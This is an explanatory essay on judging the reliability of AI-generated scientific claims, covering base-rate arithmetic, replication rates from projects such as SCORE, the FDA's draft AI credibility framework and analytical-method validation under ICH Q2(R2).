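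Enforcement varies by journal. Spokespeople for the *Science* journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* have said the journals use tools to verify references. *Science* added that it hadn't found an invented reference in any paper it had published. PLOS, which publishes *PLOS One*, said it was still looking for a way to build automated checks into its work. Robert Davison, a journal editor in Hong Kong, told The Star that most major journals already have AI policies, but that enforcement depends on editors carefully checking reference lists. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every submission automatically and screen published papers, and want research integrity databases to track fake references as a separate category.

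A journal could follow all of these rules and still publish the cancer study, because its references were real and its authors hadn't hidden how they did the analysis. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have needed the raw counts, the code, and time to run the analysis on data with no signal. The autism papers would have taken less work to catch. A rule requiring authors to state who made each diagnosis in their training data, and how, would have stopped most of them at submission.

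## How much error is acceptable for which use?

Null tests and data audits take time, and some uses need far less protection than others, so a journal need not require both for every paper that used AI. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too high is accurate enough for an oven but not for detecting a mild fever. Metrologists therefore set a target uncertainty for each use and judge the instrument against it.

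Suppose an AI system estimates from patient records how much various drugs slow the decline of kidney function, and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. One drug truly slows the decline by 30% and another by 5%. The system will put them in the right order about 99% of the time, because the 25-point gap is more than twice the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates (8 × √2, or about 11). That is accurate enough to decide which drug to study first. But if the system's estimate for a drug is 12%, the true figure could be anywhere from −4% to 28%, and a doctor can't tell from that estimate whether the drug works.

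How sure someone needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting on a true claim gains *B*, acting on a false one loses *C*, and the claim has a probability *p* of being true, then acting pays on average when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a wasted cell experiment costs a laboratory £2,000, and a true lead is worth £100,000 after expenses. Then any idea with more than a 2% chance of being true is worth testing. If acting on a false claim about a treatment would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, doctors need to be 99% sure of the claim before they act on it. This calculation is harder to apply when one party gets the gain and another the loss, as when a company sells a drug that patients take.

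### What the base rate does to a positive result

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 5% of them true, and a laboratory tests them all with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and about 48 of the 950 false ones will pass, so only about 46% of those that pass are true. That is more than enough to justify another experiment, but far too low to justify prescribing a treatment.

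The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

With the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, a positive test result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the odds start at 1 to 19, they rise to 16 to 19, a 46% probability. To reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the test would have to multiply the starting odds by 171. With power still at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

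| Base rate | False-positive rate | True passes | False passes | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.47% | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 8 | 1 | 90% |

A stricter threshold requires fewer extra subjects than one might expect. To keep 80% power, a typical experiment needs about 1.7 times as many subjects at the 0.47% threshold and 2.2 times as many at 0.09%. In the 5% case, repeating only the 88 experiments that passed takes even fewer subjects and raises the share that are true to 93%, but it loses eight of the 40 real effects. Repeating helps only if the second experiment doesn't share the first one's sources of error. For example, a contaminated reagent that produced a false positive will produce another if it is reused.

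A system that can propose hypotheses without limit makes the problem worse, because its later ideas will probably be poorer than its early ones. Suppose 5% of its best 1,000 hypotheses are true, but only 1% of the next 9,000. At the usual threshold, a laboratory that tests only the best 1,000 will get 40 true passes and about 48 false ones. If it tests all 10,000, it will get 112 true passes and about 493 false ones, so the share that are true falls from 46% to 19%.

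Cost limits how many hypotheses scientists can test with physical experiments, which is why the backlog of untested hypotheses is growing. A system that tests its ideas on an existing dataset has no comparable limit, since 100,000 tests may take only some computer time. The threshold for accepting a result then has to get stricter as the number of tests grows, and somebody has to keep a count of all the tests, including those that found nothing.

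Even a poor filter can be useful if it only decides what to test. Suppose the system rates its own 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, and gives its top ratings to half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The laboratory then tests 25 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, which saves more than 900 experiments. About 20 true ones and two false ones pass, so 89% of the passes are true. The filter missed half of the real effects, and two thirds of what it selected was false, but that is a good record for this use, provided that somebody has measured both rates.

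### How reliable published research is

The obvious benchmark for AI-generated claims is the reliability of claims that people publish, which researchers estimate by repeating published studies with new data. The largest recent attempt in the social and behavioural sciences is part of SCORE, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims. Counting each paper once, the figure was 49.3%. For nearly 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

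Tim Parker, a biologist who took no part in SCORE, told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that the low rate fits earlier, smaller studies. Results from other projects vary with the field and with the definition of success:

| Field | Studies replicated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 | 36% significant in the same direction |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% significant in the same direction |
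| Sports and exercise science | 25 | 56% significant, 28% also with a compatible effect size |
| Brazilian laboratory biomedicine | 47 | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |

The psychology and economics figures come from *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, and the sports figures from *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*. The Brazilian study, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026), is the most relevant to laboratory science. In it, 56 laboratories repeated 56 experiments that had used three common methods, and an independent committee accepted the replications of 47. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the replications. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called its evidence convincing.

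Some findings replicate well. *On the replicability of physiological responses* found consistent responses to food restriction in several species at two universities, although the laboratories used different food and different equipment for measuring metabolism.

The SCORE team calculated replication success in 13 ways and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. None of these rates is the share of published claims that are true. The method with the highest rate pools the replication with the original study, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The method with the lowest rate counts a replication as a success only if the original effect falls within the replication's confidence interval, so a replication that finds a much larger effect also counts as a failure.

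A replication can also miss a real effect that is smaller than the original study reported. SCORE's median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A replication with about 330 people has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Many of the failures could therefore be real effects that the original papers exaggerated, which would still mislead anyone who relied on the size of the effect. *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis of the SCORE data, found that evidence for zero or small effects predominated in every field except economics.

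SCORE's 49% can't be compared directly with the 79.4% of statements that experts judged accurate in Kosmos's reports, because the Kosmos experts checked whether a statement agreed with the data or the literature, while SCORE's researchers collected new evidence. Many of the papers that failed to replicate would probably have passed the Kosmos test. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to draw AI claims at random, choose the criterion for success beforehand, and test the claims on new data.

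### Should AI match that record or beat it?

People who want AI only to match the human record argue that a higher bar would be a double standard. If 60% of an AI system's claims held up, compared with 49% of those in journals, requiring 90% from AI would leave scientists relying on the worse source. A higher bar would also give authors a reason to hide their use of AI, which many already don't disclose. Human judgement is opaque too, as Peters argued against Koskinen, and journals publish people's work without measuring each author's error rate.

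The case for a higher bar starts with the number of claims. If a field publishes 1,000 claims a year and half are wrong, readers face 500 false claims. An equally reliable system that produced ten times as many claims would bring 5,000. The number of true claims would also grow tenfold, but checking doesn't keep pace. SCORE, which started in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, replicated 164 of the 3,900 papers it analysed, or about 4%. If the number of papers rose tenfold and the number of replications stayed the same, only about 0.4% of papers would be replicated, and a false claim would probably stand for much longer.

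Correlated errors strengthen the case. Suppose ten research teams each estimate a drug's effect, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their ten estimates has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2. Now suppose one AI system analyses ten datasets and is just as accurate each time, but its errors combine a shared bias with a standard deviation of 8 and random variation with a standard deviation of 6 (since 8² + 6² = 10²). Averaging reduces only the random part:

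√(8² + 6²/10) ≈ 8.2

Ten AI analyses would be as reliable together as ten human ones only if the errors in each were about 2.6 times smaller than in each human analysis. An AI system that only matched human accuracy on each study would make the combined literature less reliable.

Human errors aren't independent either, so this comparison favors people too much. In SCORE, about 80% of papers reported a larger effect than the replication found, probably in part because journals prefer to publish significant results. Averaging those papers wouldn't remove the exaggeration. How much better than people AI needs to be therefore depends on how much error the members of each group share. Researchers could estimate this by giving several human teams and several AI systems the same data with a planted effect.

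AI can be as error-prone as people when it makes a single claim that somebody will check as carefully as a human one. It needs a lower error rate than people when other researchers will pool the results, or when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them. Some uses require a lower error rate than human research has, whether the claim comes from a person or an AI. For example, a regulator deciding on a drug wouldn't accept a journal article with a 49% chance of replicating.

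### The FDA's credibility framework

In its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a way to match the evidence for an AI model to the stakes of its use. The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The goal is credibility, which the FDA defines as trust, backed by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The framework has seven steps, and the FDA illustrates the first three with two imaginary drugs.

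| Step | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The model alone predicts who is at low risk of a life-threatening reaction | The model checks images of every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| 3. Assess the risk: influence | High | Low |
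| 3. Assess the risk: consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Resulting model risk | High | Medium |

Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. The consequence of a wrong decision doesn't depend on how the company uses the model, so the company normally has to add other evidence to lower the model risk.

In step 4 the company plans how to establish credibility. It describes the model, the training data and the tests, in more detail for riskier uses. Among other things, the FDA recommends that companies:

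- test on independent data, for instance from another clinical trial or health system
- report how well the reference method itself performs
- give confidence intervals for every performance estimate
- test the person and the model together if a person has a role in the decision

In this list of topics, the FDA also uses "calibration" to mean fine adjustment of a trained model's output, which a metrologist would call adjustment. The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results, including any departures from the plan, in step 6. In step 7 the company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add training data, add safeguards, change its modelling approach, or revise or give up the intended use. For drug A, the company could keep everyone the model classifies as low-risk under a nurse's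 observation for the first six hours.

The draft doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the company and the FDA still have to agree on one, and they need to take the base rate into account. Suppose they decide that at most 1% of the participants sent home may have the reaction. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 300 test patients whom the model called low-risk, with no reactions among them. But if only 2% of all participants have the reaction, sending a random group home would carry a 2% risk, so this test would show only that the model at least halves the risk.

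The drug B example shows how a company could underrate a model's influence. Suppose the model wrongly approves a batch in which 1% of the vials are underfilled, and staff measure 20 vials. The chance that all 20 are properly filled is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so staff will usually miss the fault. An independent check reduces a model's influence only if it is likely to catch the model's mistakes.

The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers know the equations in those models and can reason about where the models stop working. With an opaque network, the assessment depends much more on the test data in step 4. The FDA also recommends that companies keep monitoring and retesting models they continue to use, as in manufacturing, because new data can differ from the training data.

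The draft excludes AI used in drug discovery, where later experiments can expose a bad idea. It also excludes tools that only make work more efficient, such as those that help write a submission, unless they affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That boundary could be hard to apply to claims about the literature, since a tool that drafts a submission may also summarise earlier trials incorrectly.

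### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The framework is still a draft, and FDA guidance documents are only recommendations even when final. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so it was already judging such evidence before the framework was proposed. Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that the comment period closed in April 2025 and advises companies to follow the draft's reasoning without waiting for the final version.

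People who shaped the agency's AI policy have left, including the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as its contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of FDA-wide efforts were now unclear. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. In November the FDA (2026) repeated on its main AI page that a regulatory framework is a priority, though under an executive order it now calls the technology "super intelligence".

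In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten non-binding joint principles for AI in drug development. GovCIO Media's *FDA Outlines AI Principles for Drug Development* explains that they apply from early research to manufacturing. According to Henderson, the EMA's own framework also covers drug discovery. In July, RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported that the FDA's drug centre had added four topics, including AI, to its list of planned guidance.

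In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". Metrology institutes, including the UK's National Physical Laboratory, are at an earlier stage.

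### What a laboratory method has to demonstrate

Drug companies already follow detailed rules for the methods that measure their products. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, adopted a full revision of its guideline *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), known as Q2(R2). The revised guideline covers methods for testing drugs before release and during storage, and has applied in the EU since June 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*.

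The guideline covers accuracy, precision, specificity (whether the method responds only to the intended substance), detection limit, quantitation limit (the smallest amount the method can measure acceptably), linearity and range. Which of these a laboratory has to demonstrate depends on what the method is for, and the same reasoning can apply to AI.

| Purpose of the method | Main things to demonstrate | Comparable use of AI |
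|---|---|---|
| Identify a substance | Specificity | Match a reference to the right paper |
| Show that an impurity is below a limit | Specificity, detection limit | Screen an analysis for errors |
| Measure the amount of an impurity | Accuracy, precision, specificity, quantitation limit, range | Estimate a rare side effect |
| Measure the active ingredient | Accuracy, precision, specificity, range | Estimate the effect of a drug |

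ICH leaves the pass marks for a test method to the company, which can derive them from the product's specification. Suppose a tablet must contain 95% to 105% of its stated dose, and one contains 93%. A method whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points would pass that tablet about 25% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 1 point would pass it about 2% of the time. The company can decide how many faulty tablets it is willing to miss, then work back to the precision it needs. A scientist could do the same for an AI system that estimates drug effects, starting from the smallest effect that would change a treatment.

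Two other ideas would carry over well. The first is the reportable range, which European Pharmaceutical Review's *Validation of analytical procedures* explains as running from the lowest to the highest result for which the laboratory has suitable accuracy and precision data. An AI system tested only on drug effects between 10% and 40% should therefore not report one of 2%. The second is that a laboratory with no reference standard for an impurity can show specificity by comparing its results with those of a method that works on a different principle. For AI, that method would be a human team or a conventional statistical analysis, not a second language model.

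### Who should do the testing

The FDA's framework puts the developer or its customer in charge of the tests, and the agency reviews the results. Developers have the logs and the code, and they can test a system before anyone relies on it. But they also profit from a good score and decide which tests to publish. Google's researchers, for example, audited their own system alongside its rivals. A developer's report of its own failures is more convincing than its report of good results, and exaggerating is riskier for developers when customers run their own tests.

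Users know best how they will use a tool, and they suffer directly when it misleads them. But testing takes time from research, scientists get little credit for it, and one laboratory can rarely test enough cases. With 50 cases, a laboratory can measure a 5% error rate only to within about 6 percentage points. If 100 laboratories pooled 50 cases each, they could measure it to within 0.6 points. Each laboratory would benefit from the pool even if it contributed nothing, so somebody would have to organise it and require contributions. The laboratories would also have to publish separate results for each type of question.

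Journals have more power over authors than a testing body does because they can refuse a paper. They could benefit from fewer embarrassing retractions, but reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time. Asking authors to submit the result of a null test would take a journal very little effort, and reviewers could rerun the test for the papers that matter most. But journals can't protect scientists who use AI output long before anyone writes a paper, and they see only the results that authors choose to submit.

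Accredited laboratories could spread the cost of testing over many customers. An outside body would check their competence, as already happens for calibration laboratories under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A single trusted laboratory could also keep a set of test cases secret, so that they do not leak into training data. But secrecy is hard to maintain with a commercial model, because every question passes through the developer's servers. The laboratory would need either a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or a steady supply of new questions. If developers pay for the tests and can choose the laboratory, they may favour a lenient one.

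Some tests benefit everyone but earn nothing for the people who run them. Replication is the clearest case, which is why SCORE needed public money. A similar programme for AI would have to be much faster, because SCORE took about seven years to report on published papers, and the system behind an AI claim may disappear within months. A public funder could pay for continuous retesting of a small random sample of AI claims and publish the results by system and version.

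When a system wrongly sends trial participants home, patients bear most of the harm, and they can't test the system themselves. For uses like that, the people who profit from the system shouldn't have the final say on how much error is acceptable. Under the FDA's draft, either the company or the agency can find a model inadequate, so the company's own approval isn't enough.
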